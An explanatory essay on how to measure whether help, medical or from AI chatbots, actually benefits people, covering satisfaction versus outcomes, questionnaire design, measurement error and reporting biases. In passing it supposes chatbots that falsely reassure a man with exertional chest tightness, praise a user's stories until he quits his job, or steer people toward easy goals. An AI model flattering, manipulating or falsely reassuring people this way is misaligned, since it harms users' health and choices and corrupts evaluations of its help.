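Antibiotics for colds and coughs are a clear example. Viruses cause most of these infections in adults, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 video or telephone consultations for such infections with 85 doctors on one US service. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 66% ended with an antibiotic, 15% with another prescription and 18% with no prescription. Patients were more satisfied when they got antibiotics, and Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers found no patient or doctor characteristics associated with satisfaction.

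CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes the same pattern in a study of more than 12,000 children's consultations. Over half ended with antibiotics, and doctors who prescribed them were more than three times as likely to receive a five-star rating.

Neither study assigned prescriptions at random, so patients who got antibiotics may have differed from those who did not. Some of the infections may also have been bacterial. But an unnecessary antibiotic could easily please a patient who expected a prescription, got one, and recovered within days, as most people with a cold do anyway. Like the tenant whose landlord had already arranged the payment, the patient cannot tell that the help made no difference. Every unnecessary course also helps bacteria become resistant, but this harm is hard for the patient to see because much of it falls on other people.

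There is less evidence about opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. Jerant and colleagues list them among the potentially harmful treatments that doctors may agree to in order to protect their scores, and the Center for Health Journalism mentions earlier studies suggesting that this sometimes happens. This evidence shows that doctors have a motive to prescribe opioids, but not how often they act on it. A link between opioids and satisfaction would also be harder to interpret than the one for antibiotics, which cannot cure a cold. Opioids can relieve real pain, so a patient may be satisfied because the drug helped.

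Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, which usually gets better without them. They also cite evidence that doctors can refuse a patient's request and still keep the patient satisfied if they address the worry behind it, though this takes longer.

Sanghavi and colleagues tested whether primary care professionals who provide more unnecessary care get better patient ratings. They studied 100,743 professionals and eight services that are usually unnecessary, such as early scans for ordinary back pain and prostate cancer tests for men aged 75 or over. They measured unnecessary care in one sample of each professional's patients and took the ratings from a separate sample, so that one patient's illness or temperament could not affect both.

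They divided the professionals into ten groups by how much unnecessary care their patients received. On ratings of care, doctors and access to appointments, no two groups differed by more than 0.058 points out of 10. The one large difference was in waiting times, which patients rated almost half a point worse in the group with the most unnecessary care. These results do not contradict the antibiotic studies, because unnecessary help probably raises a helper's ratings most when the person wants it. A patient may be delighted to get an antibiotic they asked for but indifferent to an extra blood test their doctor adds routinely.

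### Experience and recovery after surgery in England

The studies of deaths and hospital stays relied on events that most patients never experience. *Relationship between patient reported experience (PREMs) and patient reported outcomes (PROMs)* (Black, Varaganum and Hutchings, 2014) compared patients' experience of care in England with their own reports of how well they had recovered, using data on 4,089 hip replacements, 4,501 knee replacements and 1,793 groin hernia repairs.

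Patients filled in a patient-reported outcome measure before the operation and again three or six months after it. For hip operations, the measure had 12 questions about pain and everyday activities, with a total score from 0 (severe problems) to 48 (no problems). Six weeks after the operation, patients also filled in a questionnaire about their experience of eight aspects of care, including respect, pain control, cleanliness, and communication with doctors and nurses.

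The correlation between experience and improvement was about 0.2 for hip and knee patients, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise exactly together. Differences in experience therefore accounted for about 4% of the differences in improvement. The correlations were lower, between 0.1 and 0.14, with a more general measure of health. Hip patients improved by 20 points on average, and those whose experience score was 1.5 points higher out of 10 improved by about 2 points more.

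Patients could be content with their care even after a bad result. Those who said their hip was "much better" rated their experience 8.8 out of 10 on average, and those who said it was "much worse" still rated it 6.9.

Patients with better experiences were also less likely to report complications, with odds around 30% lower for each 1.5-point improvement in experience. Black and colleagues give several possible reasons. Surgeons who communicate badly may also operate badly. Good explanations may give patients realistic expectations, so they judge the result more favourably. A good recovery may also lead patients to overlook rudeness from staff. The order of the questionnaires does not show which explanation is right, because after six weeks patients already had some idea of how their recovery was going.

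Black and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2 between patients' reported experience and their outcomes, and conclude that experience cannot stand in for outcome. The weak correlation is evidence against some surgeons' worry that outcome questionnaires merely recorded how contented patients were with their hospital treatment. It is also evidence against some managers' belief that nobody needed to measure outcomes if patients reported a good experience. Only about half of the patients completed every questionnaire, though, and the results may not apply to other kinds of care.

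The relationship between satisfaction and outcomes can also change over time. *Patient Satisfaction with Hospital-Based Outpatient Rehabilitation After Stroke in Sweden* found that men who were satisfied with their rehabilitation were more likely to be satisfied with their lives when the rehabilitation ended, but that this link had weakened a year later.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

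None of the studies so far in this section randomly assigned people to their care. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts did, and its participants' opinions of the help were a poor measure of how it had affected them.

Richard Clark Cabot, a doctor and social philosopher, started the study in 1935 to prevent boys from turning to crime. Brandon Welsh, its present director, says in the podcast episode *When Helping Hurts* that Cabot was appalled by how many boys from Boston's juvenile court reoffended, and that the study was the first randomised experiment on a social programme. It involved 506 boys from poor districts, aged 5 to 13 according to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022). The researchers matched the boys in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for the programme. For about five years, counsellors visited these boys at home and arranged activities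 and other help for them. The other boys received no special services.

In *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, McCord (1978) traced the men three decades after the programme ended. About two-thirds of the participants who answered her questions said the programme had helped them, and some remembered their counsellors fondly.

The comparison with the other men gave a different result. The first two follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, found no difference in crime between the groups, according to Northeastern University's summary. McCord later found that the men who had received help were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to have suffered from alcoholism, mental illness, high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before 35.

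Without the second group, the programme would have looked like a success. A man who had gone to a summer camp and later stayed out of prison could reasonably credit his counsellor. Gratitude may also have influenced the men's answers.

The extent of the harm is less certain. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance may account for some of the differences. She found records for 494 of the 506 men but did not always exclude the partner of a missing man, which slightly weakens the original matching. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed the men up 72 years after the programme and found no important difference in mortality between the groups. They concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted. This is compatible with the early deaths McCord found, because a difference in deaths before 35 can disappear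 from the totals as both groups grow old. Even on the most favourable interpretation, the follow-ups show no sign of the lasting benefit that most of the men believed they had received.

### What patients can and cannot judge

Hays argues convincingly that patients are the best source of information about communication, courtesy and access to care. A surgeon may be wrong to think she explained an operation clearly, but the patient knows whether he understood it. Patients also know things about their own health that no test can measure as well, such as how much their hip hurts on the stairs or whether they can sleep. Many of the English patients praised the staff while reporting a disappointing result, so they could evidently judge their treatment by staff separately from their health.

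Patients are much less able to judge the technical quality of their treatment. Fenton and colleagues cite a study of frail older people whose ratings of their care were not associated with how closely it met medical standards. A patient can't usually tell whether the doctor chose the right drug or missed a warning sign in a blood test, especially if nothing has gone wrong yet. Unnecessary treatment, such as an antibiotic for a cold, is even harder to recognise.

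## Choosing the outcome and building a questionnaire for it

Before patients can report an outcome, such as how much a hip hurts on the stairs, someone has to choose which outcome to ask about. That choice can be difficult when the question is whether an AI's help benefited someone. It is easy for a tenant who wants her deposit back, because she can check her bank statement to see whether she got it. But many people who use a chatbot want something vaguer, and a few want something that would harm them.

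### Whose standard counts

A researcher could judge the result by the person's stated goal, the goal the person would have had if they had known the relevant facts, the person's own later judgement, or an expert's standard. These four standards largely agree in the tenant's case but conflict in harder ones.

Suppose a man's chest feels tight whenever he climbs stairs. He asks a chatbot to confirm that it is only indigestion, the chatbot does so, and he sleeps well. The help met his stated goal, but a doctor would call it a dangerous failure, because tightness that comes on with effort can be a sign of heart disease. The help also failed to meet his informed goal. He wanted reassurance because he wants to be well, and he would want an examination if he knew what the symptom could mean. His later judgement is less dependable, because he will remember a lucky guess as good advice if he has indigestion,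 and he can't give a judgement if he dies of a heart attack.

Reassurance can be a good goal. A woman with incurable cancer may have already heard everything her doctors know and want an hour of comforting conversation. More information would not change what she wants, so an oncologist who marked the conversation down for leaving out survival rates would be applying the wrong standard.

Another woman has had severe arthritis for ten years and no longer expects to leave the house. She asks a chatbot only for ways to pass the time, and is pleased when it suggests audiobooks. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, because she has limited her wishes to what seems possible. Her stated goal is easy to meet, and her later judgement may be no more demanding, since a person who has accepted staying indoors can remain content there for life. If she has never heard that a hip replacement might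 get her walking again, her informed goal is probably different. If she has heard and no longer cares, it is unclear what more information would add. An expert's measure of how far she can walk would at least show what she is missing. But outsiders can also mistake contentment for resignation when a disabled person has found other things to value. The best test available is to tell her about the operation and see whether she wants it.

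The standards are hardest to apply when the AI has changed the person's goal. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help with an application for promotion. Over several weeks it praises the short stories he mentions, and he drops the application, resigns and starts a novel. The help failed if researchers judge it by his original goal, but succeeded if they judge it by his new one. If they always used the original goal, they would count every change of mind as a failure, including those a good teacher brings about, but if they always used the new one, an AI could succeed by persuading people to want whatever it had given them. Experts can't say whether a novel is worth more than a promotion, though they can point out relevant facts, such as that his savings will last four months.

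Whether the new goal is his own depends largely on how he came to change his mind. If he would still choose the novel after hearing the case against it from someone else, and after learning that the chatbot praises nearly everyone's stories, the goal is probably his own. Researchers can't test every user this way, but they can record people's goals before the first conversation, ask again afterwards, and report the results measured against both sets of goals.

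Anyone who sets aside what people say they want can be accused of paternalism, of replacing the person's idea of a good life with their own. The charge matters even though measuring an outcome forces nobody to do anything, because a developer may train the next model on whatever researchers measure, and that model would then steer people by the researchers' standard. Researchers can respond by separating a person's goals from their beliefs about how to reach them. The doctor who objects to the false reassurance relies on the man's own wish to stay alive and corrects only his belief about his chest. The oncologist would be overruling the woman's goals, and has no special authority to do that. The woman with arthritis remains a hard case because her circumstances have shaped both her goals and her beliefs. A developer who relies on approval ratings faces the same charge, because those ratings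 are also a standard that the users didn't choose.

### Writing the questions

Medicine uses a compromise in which patients as a group have the main say in what matters, and specialists work out how to measure it. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) is the US Food and Drug Administration's current, non-binding guidance on measuring how patients feel and function, which companies can consult when they want to show regulators that a treatment helps patients. The treatment should affect what the agency calls a *meaningful aspect of health*, some part of feeling or functioning in daily life that is important to patients.

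A company starts by asking patients, and often carers and doctors, how the illness affects daily life. It then picks something specific enough to measure, which can leave out much of what matters to patients. If they care about everything they do with their legs, for example, a six-minute walking test covers only part of it.

The company must also decide who should answer the questionnaire. Only the patient can feel her pain, so a teenager should answer for herself. A child under two can't do this, so a parent reports the behaviour they can see. The FDA discourages parents and carers from answering as if they were the patient, because they would have to guess what the patient feels.

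If a suitable questionnaire already exists, the FDA generally prefers it to a new one. Otherwise the company writes questions with patients' help and tests them in *cognitive interviews*, where patients explain what they think each question means and how they chose their answer. A common fault is asking two things at once, as in "Are you tired and in pain?" Small changes of wording can matter too. Asking about the past seven days instead of the past day may in effect create a new questionnaire, though moving a questionnaire from paper to a tablet is unlikely to affect the scores.

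The PHQ-9, a well-known questionnaire for depression, asks how often in the past two weeks a patient has had each of nine symptoms, including low mood and loss of interest. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The symptoms are the nine that American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual lists for depression. Because the profession chose what to ask about, the score partly reflects an expert's standard, even though the patient gives the answers.

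Hip patients in the English comparison of experience and recovery filled in the Oxford Hip Score. Each of its 12 answers scores from 0 to 4, so the best total is 48. Patients can struggle even with this established questionnaire. For *Measurement of patient perceptions of pain and disability*, McMurray, Heaton and colleagues interviewed people at two hospitals in the north of England before and after hip replacements. They describe practical difficulties that patients had in completing the score, and call for rethinking parts of its structure and underlying ideas.

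The developers also have to decide how to add up the answers. The FDA distinguishes two common cases. In the first, every answer reflects a single underlying condition, as when difficulty walking a block and difficulty with stairs both come from poor mobility. In the second, the items together define what is being measured, as washing, dressing and eating make up basic daily activities. A person may manage one of these and not another, so the developers have to justify which items they include and how much each counts toward the score, for example by showing that patients consider all the activities equally important.

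Researchers choosing between existing questionnaires can judge them using standards from COSMIN, an international initiative. Under *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, reviewers should check whether the content of every questionnaire suits its purpose, and assess each subscale separately. A single overall verdict could hide the difference between a dependable section on pain and a poor one on mood. The accompanying checklist for judging the quality of the studies is in its third version (COSMIN, 2024).

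### Testing the questionnaire

*Validity* is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. The FDA used to describe several kinds of validity but now treats it as one concept supported by different sources of evidence. On this view, a questionnaire can only be validated for a particular interpretation and use. The PHQ-9, for example, may be valid for grading depression in a clinic but useless for finding out whether an AI improved someone's essay.

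The PHQ-9's developers gave it to 6,000 patients in American clinics. Mental health professionals who did not know the scores then interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone. Those they diagnosed with major depression had scored 17.1 on average, those with a milder depressive disorder 10.4, and those with neither 3.3. As one would expect, the scores also correlated more strongly with a general measure of mental health (0.73) than with a measure of bodily pain (0.33).

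A score of 10 or more identified 88% of the people with major depression, and 88% of the others scored below 10. Because only 41 of the 580 people had major depression, most of those who scored 10 or more did not have it (67 of 103). The questionnaire can therefore be good for tracking how severe someone's symptoms are but a poor basis for concluding that they are depressed.

*Reliability* is the extent to which differences in scores reflect real differences between people instead of random error. A common check is to ask people twice while their condition is stable. The interval should be long enough for them to forget their first answers and short enough that nothing has changed. For the PHQ-9, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, but patients gave the second set of answers in a telephone interview within 48 hours of the first, so some may have remembered what they had written.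 Another check is *internal consistency*, which is how strongly the answers within one questionnaire are correlated with each other. It needs only one sitting, but it can't show whether people would answer the same way a week later.

A questionnaire also has to be *sensitive to change*, meaning that its score changes when the person's condition does. One that asked only whether a patient could walk at all might be valid and reliable and still miss most of the benefit of a new hip. *Questionnaire on the perceptions of patients about total hip replacement*, the paper that introduced the Oxford Hip Score, followed 220 patients from before the operation to six months after it. It also compared the score with a surgeon's assessment and checked the questionnaire's reliability by having patients repeat it. In later NHS data, the average score rose from 18 before surgery to 40 afterwards, so the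 questionnaire clearly detects changes as large as those a hip replacement usually brings.

The FDA advises against trying a new questionnaire for the first time in the trial that will decide whether a treatment reaches the market. If the trial finds no effect, nobody will know whether the treatment didn't work or the questionnaire failed to detect its effect.

### How much change matters

A large enough trial can detect an improvement that no patient would notice. The *minimal important difference* is the smallest change on a scale that matters to the people concerned. Researchers usually estimate it by giving people the questionnaire before and after treatment, then asking whether they are much better, a little better, about the same, a little worse or much worse. The estimate is the average change among those who answer "a little better".

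Smith, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting minimally important changes for the Oxford Hip and Knee scores*, applied this method to 184,509 hip patients in England. Patients who said they were a little better had gained 12.6 points on average, but those who said they were about the same had gained 7.7.

| Score before surgery | Patients | Average gain, "about the same" | Average gain, "a little better" | Gap between the two |
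| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 or less | 109,817 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| 20 to 29 | 57,033 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| 30 to 39 | 16,040 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 40 or more | 1,619 | −3.1 | −2.0 | 1.1 |
| All | 184,509 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 4.9 |

The overall gap of 4.9 is close to the figure of about 5 that *Minimal important change or difference for the oxford hip and knee scores* (Harris, Price and colleagues, 2013) recommends for comparing different patients, as in a trial. The paper puts the important change within the same patients at about 11. A researcher who used 11 to judge the difference between two treatments could dismiss a treatment that patients would value.

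The table also shows that the important change depends heavily on where people start. Patients with the worst hips had gained 15.3 points when they called themselves a little better, while those with the best hips had lost 2. Smith and colleagues say this is because people in poor health need a bigger improvement before they report one. Some of the pattern probably comes from the method. A patient who starts at 40 can gain at most 8 points, and one who filled in the first form on an unusually bad day will tend to score higher the next time even if the hip is no better. When the researchers grouped patients by a separate general health questionnaire, which reduces this problem, the important change still fell, but only from 15.5 to 8.6. The sample also covers only 38% of the hip operations in the period.

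The figures are much smaller for patients with depression. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 people in UK primary care four times, two weeks apart. Each time, people filled in the PHQ-9 and said how their moods and feelings had changed since the last visit. Among those with moderate symptoms, the scores of people who felt better had fallen by about 21%, and a fall of 1.7 points was the threshold that best separated them from people who felt the same. The threshold hardly worked for people with mild symptoms, because only 35% of those who felt better had improved by more than that.

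Because of this dependence on the starting point, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, proposed instead defining the minimal important difference as the change that gives a person with a particular starting score a 50% chance of saying they feel better. They looked for this change in data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials.

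*Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) points out that studies ask people how much they have changed, but few ask whether the change was important to them. A person can notice that they sleep slightly better and not care much. Researchers also disagree about which answer marks an important change. Some accept "a little better" and others require "much better", which gives a far higher threshold for the same questionnaire. People may also need a different amount of change to feel worse than to feel better. In one group of cancer patients, the scores of those who reported getting worse had changed by considerably more points than the scores of those who reported a comparable improvement.

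### Separating change from noise

Even if everyone agreed that 5 points mattered, one person's score could move by 5 points through random error alone. The size of this error follows from the spread of scores and the questionnaire's reliability. Take a standard deviation of 5 points, a plausible figure for the PHQ-9, and a reliability of 0.84, as in its retest:

standard error of measurement = 5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.0

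This is the typical error in a single score. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in the change is √2 times as large, or about 2.8 points. If a person's condition has not altered, 95% of the changes they could show will fall within 1.96 times that amount:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 2.0 ≈ 5.5

A patient whose score drops by 5 may therefore have improved by an amount that matters, but the drop could also be measurement error. The PHQ-9 moves in whole points, so the smallest drop that counts as reliable is 6. The NHS talking-therapy programme also counts a change in one patient as reliable from 6 points, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* cites a lower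 threshold of 5 for a meaningful improvement. The 1.7 points that Kounali and colleagues found are well within the measurement error for any one person.

Random errors largely cancel out in a group average, because some people score too high and others too low. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of injured runners, therefore divides the smallest detectable change for one person by the square root of the number of people. For 100 people, the smallest detectable change in the average is 5.5 ÷ 10, or 0.55 points. An average improvement of 5 points would be clearly detectable, although nobody could say with confidence which of the 100 people had improved.

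This calculation covers only measurement error. People's actual improvement also varies, so estimating the effect on people in general requires more participants than the formula gives. An average can hide this variation. A mean improvement of 5 could come from 100 people who each improved by 5, or from 50 who improved by 10 and 50 who did not improve. Adding participants does not cancel out errors that push everyone's scores in the same direction, such as response shift, where people's answers change because their own standards have changed.

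Published figures for the smallest detectable change on the same questionnaire can also differ. For the Oxford Hip Score, at 90% confidence, Harris and colleagues put it at 5 points, and Smith and colleagues put it at 7.8. Smith and colleagues based their calculation on the spread of patients' gains, which was wider than the spread of their scores before surgery. A reader judging whether a reported change is real therefore needs to know how the researchers calculated the threshold.

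### Letting each person set the goals

Nearly everyone who has a hip replaced wants less pain and more movement, so the same 12 questions suit most of them. But in fields such as rehabilitation, two people on the same programme may want different things. *Goal attainment scaling*, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman devised in the 1960s to evaluate mental health services, gives each person their own scale. Before the help begins, the person chooses a few goals and describes five possible results for each, from −2 (much less than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much more than expected). A tenant with a £1,000 deposit at stake might write the following.

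| Level | Deposit returned | Time spent on the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | Nothing | More than 20 hours |
| −1 | Up to £399 | 11 to 20 hours |
| 0 | £400 to £699 | 6 to 10 hours |
| +1 | £700 to £899 | 3 to 5 hours |
| +2 | £900 or more | Less than 3 hours |

She recovers £750 and spends eight hours on the dispute, so she is one level above target on the first goal and on target for the second. The formula for the overall score is

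score = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √((1 − r)Σw² + r(Σw)²)

where x is the level reached on each goal, w is the weight the person gives that goal, and r is the assumed correlation between one person's results on different goals, usually 0.3. The part under the square root scales the result so that, if the assumptions hold, scores across many people will have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. With two goals of weight 1, the tenant's score is

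50 + 10 × 1 / √(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4) = 50 + 10 / √2.6 ≈ 56

A score of 50 means that things went as expected, so 56 is somewhat better than that.

Easy goals inflate the scores. If the tenant had been more pessimistic and put anything over £600 at +2, the same £750 would have given her a score of 62. People who set their own targets have some reason to aim low, and so does a helper who is judged by the scores. Honest forecasts can also be wrong, particularly from someone who has never been in a dispute with a landlord.

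Scores from different people are also hard to compare. Two people may both score 56, one for walking unaided again and the other for keeping a tidier garden. The formula treats every step between levels as equal, although the step from nothing to £300 may mean more to someone short of money than the step from £800 to £950. Because the goals are fixed in advance, a person who sensibly gives one up gets a lower score. The man who dropped his application for promotion would score −2 on that goal whether or not dropping it was the right decision.

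Some of these problems are smaller in a randomized trial. If researchers agree on goals with each person before randomly assigning the help, easy goals will raise both groups' scores about equally, so the groups can still be compared. But if the goals are so easy that almost everyone reaches +2, the scores will barely differ even if one kind of help is better. It is also sensible to have an independent person check that the levels are realistic, and to have someone who doesn't know which help a person received decide which level they reached.

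### Outcomes for an assistant with many uses

The same chatbot may draft a tenant's letter, explain a rash, correct an essay and keep a widower company. A questionnaire is valid only for particular uses, so no single set of questions about hip function, mood or finances will suit all four.

When the people in a study want help with the same thing, researchers can use an existing measure. The PHQ-9 is a reasonable choice for people who want help with depression, though researchers should check that people who use a chatbot at home understand the questions the same way clinic patients do. Researchers can establish how much money the tenants got back without a questionnaire about their feelings.

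When people use AI for a mixture of purposes, a general measure of health or well-being puts the results on a common scale, but it may barely change when someone recovers a deposit. A comparison of the Oxford Hip Score with a general health questionnaire showed a similar trade-off. More patients completed the hip score, and parts of it responded more strongly to the hip operation, but the general questionnaire picked up wider physical problems that the hip score left out. A study of AI help could use both kinds of measure, a specific one for the purpose people had in mind and a general one for effects they had not thought of. The FDA likewise encourages companies to consider measuring anything a treatment might make worse. For the widower, that could include how often he sees his friends.

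Goal attainment scaling works best when people use the AI for different purposes, and AI makes it cheaper, since a chatbot could interview thousands of people about their goals. But the chatbot that gives the help should not also set the targets, because it could suggest easy ones or talk people out of ambitious ones. A five-level scale isn't worth the trouble for a request like a crossword clue, so a study should reserve the method for requests whose results matter to the person and take time to arrive.

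Developers who combine questions about time saved, problems solved and feeling understood into one "helpfulness" score would have to defend their choice of items and weights, as with the list of daily activities. If feeling understood counts for as much as solving the problem, a sympathetic chatbot that gives bad advice could tie with a brusque one that gives good advice. Reporting the parts separately would show users the trade-off and let them decide which matters more to them.

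Who answers the questions matters as much here as in medicine. The FDA wants children who can report for themselves to do so without help from parents or researchers, who might influence the answers. By the same reasoning, people should answer questions about a chatbot's help outside the chat. A developer might prefer to have another AI model read the transcripts and estimate how well each user fared. That would resemble a carer answering as if they were the patient, which the FDA discourages. A model can identify what is visible in a transcript, such as a user's statement that the landlord has paid, but the widower himself should be asked whether he is less lonely.

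## How self-reported outcomes mislead

When an error pushes most people's answers in the same direction, a larger study only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Several such errors affect what people report about themselves after receiving help. Some make the help look better than it was, and others hide a real benefit.

### Changing standards

A man whose hip has hurt for years may rate his pain at 5 out of 10 because he has forgotten what a painless day is like. After an operation, he remembers what one is like and gives a much milder ache the same score. This is *response shift*, a change in a person's standards, priorities or understanding that alters their answers even if their condition is the same.

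In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who study quality of life, set out the standard account of how the meaning of a person's self-ratings can change. The man with the hip has changed his standard for pain. Someone else may come to care less about work and more about family, and so rate the same life higher. A third person may start to think of health as peace of mind instead of fitness. The direction of the error depends on the person's situation. People who are recovering often raise their standards, which hides some of the gain, while people who are getting worse often lower them, which hides some of the decline.

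The usual remedy is the *then-test*, which asks people afterwards to re-rate how they were before. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* used it with patients who had surgery for glioma, a type of brain tumour. They rated their health before the operation and again six months later. Immediately after the second rating, they re-rated their pre-operation health as they now saw it. A nurse told them not to try to remember and copy their first answers.

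A patient might rate her health at 50 out of 100 before treatment and 55 afterwards, then look back and lower her original rating to 35.

response shift = re-rated start − original start = 35 − 50 = −15

adjusted change = final rating − re-rated start = 55 − 35 = 20

The ordinary comparison shows a gain of 5, but by her present standard she has gained 20.

Response shift is easy to find but usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 found response shift in at least one test. But the studies ran 4,868 tests in total, about 32 each. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a study has about an 80% chance of finding at least one effect where none exists. The share of all tests that found response shift is more informative. It was 16.3%, which is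 well above the 5% expected by chance, though most tests found none. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes*, a review of cancer studies, found 17 that reported the size of the effect. It was negligible or small in 12, medium in four and large in one, which concerned fatigue.

The then-test also relies on memory, which is a serious fault. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied how patients answer then-test questions and concluded, in the words of their title, that "using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases."

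### Unreliable memories

People remember an unpleasant experience mainly by its worst moment and its end. Daniel Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier showed this with patients having a colonoscopy. According to Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds*, patients rated their pain every 60 seconds during the procedure and later recalled how much they had felt in total. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, as Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013) reports. The worst pain and the pain near the end predicted how patients felt about the procedure afterwards, but its length did not.

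Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested the idea in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments milder. These patients remembered the whole examination as less unpleasant than the other patients did, even though theirs lasted longer.

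A course of help will get too much credit for its earlier weeks if it ends well, and too little if it ends badly. A questionnaire about the past month can have the same problem if the last few days were unusual.

People also use their beliefs about the help to work out how they were before it. In a 1980s experiment, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades. But afterwards, the students who took it remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported at the time, so they believed they had improved. They seem to have assumed that the course worked and concluded that they must have been worse before it.

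This is a particular problem for the then-test. If the patient in the example re-rates her starting point at 35, she may now understand how ill she was, or she may assume she must have been very ill because the treatment is supposed to work. The calculated change is the same in both cases. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, tried to correct the then-test for memory errors. Its results suggest that such errors are likely in patients like these, so an uncorrected then-test is hard to trust.

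The best protection against faulty memory is to record people's condition before the help starts and to ask about short, recent periods. But frequent questions are tiring, and someone having a terrible week may not answer. A memory may also matter even if it is inaccurate, since a patient who remembers a colonoscopy as unbearable may refuse the next one.

### Courtesy and effort

Most people find it hard to tell a helper to their face that the help was useless, so their reports make the help look better than it was, especially when the helper asks the questions. People who have worked hard at something have another reason to speak well of it. If a woman who had spent two months on exercises from a chatbot said they did nothing, she would have to admit that she had wasted her time.

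People can be polite even to machines. In experiments from the 1990s cited by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when they answered on that computer than when they answered on paper or on another computer. One of these experiments had only 30 participants. In Aharoni and Fridlund's own study, participants tried harder to please an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer, which suggests that courtesy to machines has limits.

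People may be less swayed by politeness when they fill in a plain form than when they answer a friendly chatbot. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster towards an AI than towards a person. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, reports that people may be franker about sensitive subjects in automated surveys. But it also cites research in which people revealed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots and were slightly more likely to give answers that made them look good.

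An anonymous form from someone unconnected with the help removes much of the reason to be polite. But it leaves no way to ask what a person meant by a vague answer, and people may ignore a request from a stranger. It also doesn't remove people's wish to justify the effort they put in. A study can address this by giving the comparison group something equally laborious to do, but it then compares two demanding programmes instead of comparing the help with doing nothing.

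### Scales with no room left

A person who gives the top score the first time cannot show any improvement the second time. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*. It hides gains among people who started well and makes a very good helper look no better than a good one. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, and it can hide harm because someone who already has the worst possible score cannot report getting worse.

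Anthropic (2025) built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews, and used it to interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Afterwards, the participants rated their satisfaction with the conversation from 1 to 7. Almost half (49.6%) chose 7, and 97.6% chose 5 or more. If Anthropic built a better interviewer, those who chose 7 could not rate it higher. Outcome scales have the same limit. The hip patients who began at 40 out of 48, for example, could gain at most 8 points.

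Researchers can add harder questions, such as whether a patient can run, to easier ones, such as whether she can walk. But a longer questionnaire puts some people off, and results from a changed one are hard to compare with earlier results. Researchers can also limit a study to people who have room to improve, but the results then apply only to such people, many of whom would have improved anyway.

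### Missing replies

People who reply to a follow-up survey often differ from those who don't, and they may differ in the outcome the survey is meant to measure. Someone whose chatbot failed to lift his mood may have deleted the app and have no interest in answering questions about it.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people with low mood use an AI and 100 similar people do not. After two months, 50 people in each group feel better, so the AI has had no effect. The researchers can't observe this directly and must rely on the replies they receive from participants.

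| | With the AI | Without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feel better | 50 | 50 |
| Feel better and reply | 40 | 30 |
| Do not feel better | 50 | 50 |
| Do not feel better but reply | 20 | 30 |
| Total replies | 60 | 60 |
| **Share of replies from people who feel better** | **67%** | **50%** |

The AI seems to have helped an extra 17 people in every 100. The response rate is 60% in both groups, so comparing the rates would not reveal a problem.

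Self-reports can also make outcomes look worse than they were if angry people are keener to reply, or if people who have recovered lose interest. Surveys of a product's current users, though, are likely to miss people with bad results, since those who got nothing from the product have often left. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users what they wanted from AI and whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and 81% said yes. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found enough value to keep using Claude, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. A single step at any time was also enough for a yes.

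The best remedy is to follow up with people who haven't replied, although this costs money and some will never answer. Researchers can also estimate the missing answers using those of similar people who did reply. In the invented trial, whether people with the AI replied depended on how they felt at the end. This method would therefore fail if those who felt better and those who felt worse had looked alike at the start.

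A more cautious method is to work out the best and worst cases. With the AI, 40 people are known to feel better and 40 are missing, so the true number is between 40 and 80. Without it, the number is between 30 and 70. The AI could therefore have helped up to 50 more people per 100 or harmed up to 30. This range requires no assumptions about the missing people, but it is too wide to be very useful, so it is worth spending money to get replies.

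### Knowing which help one received

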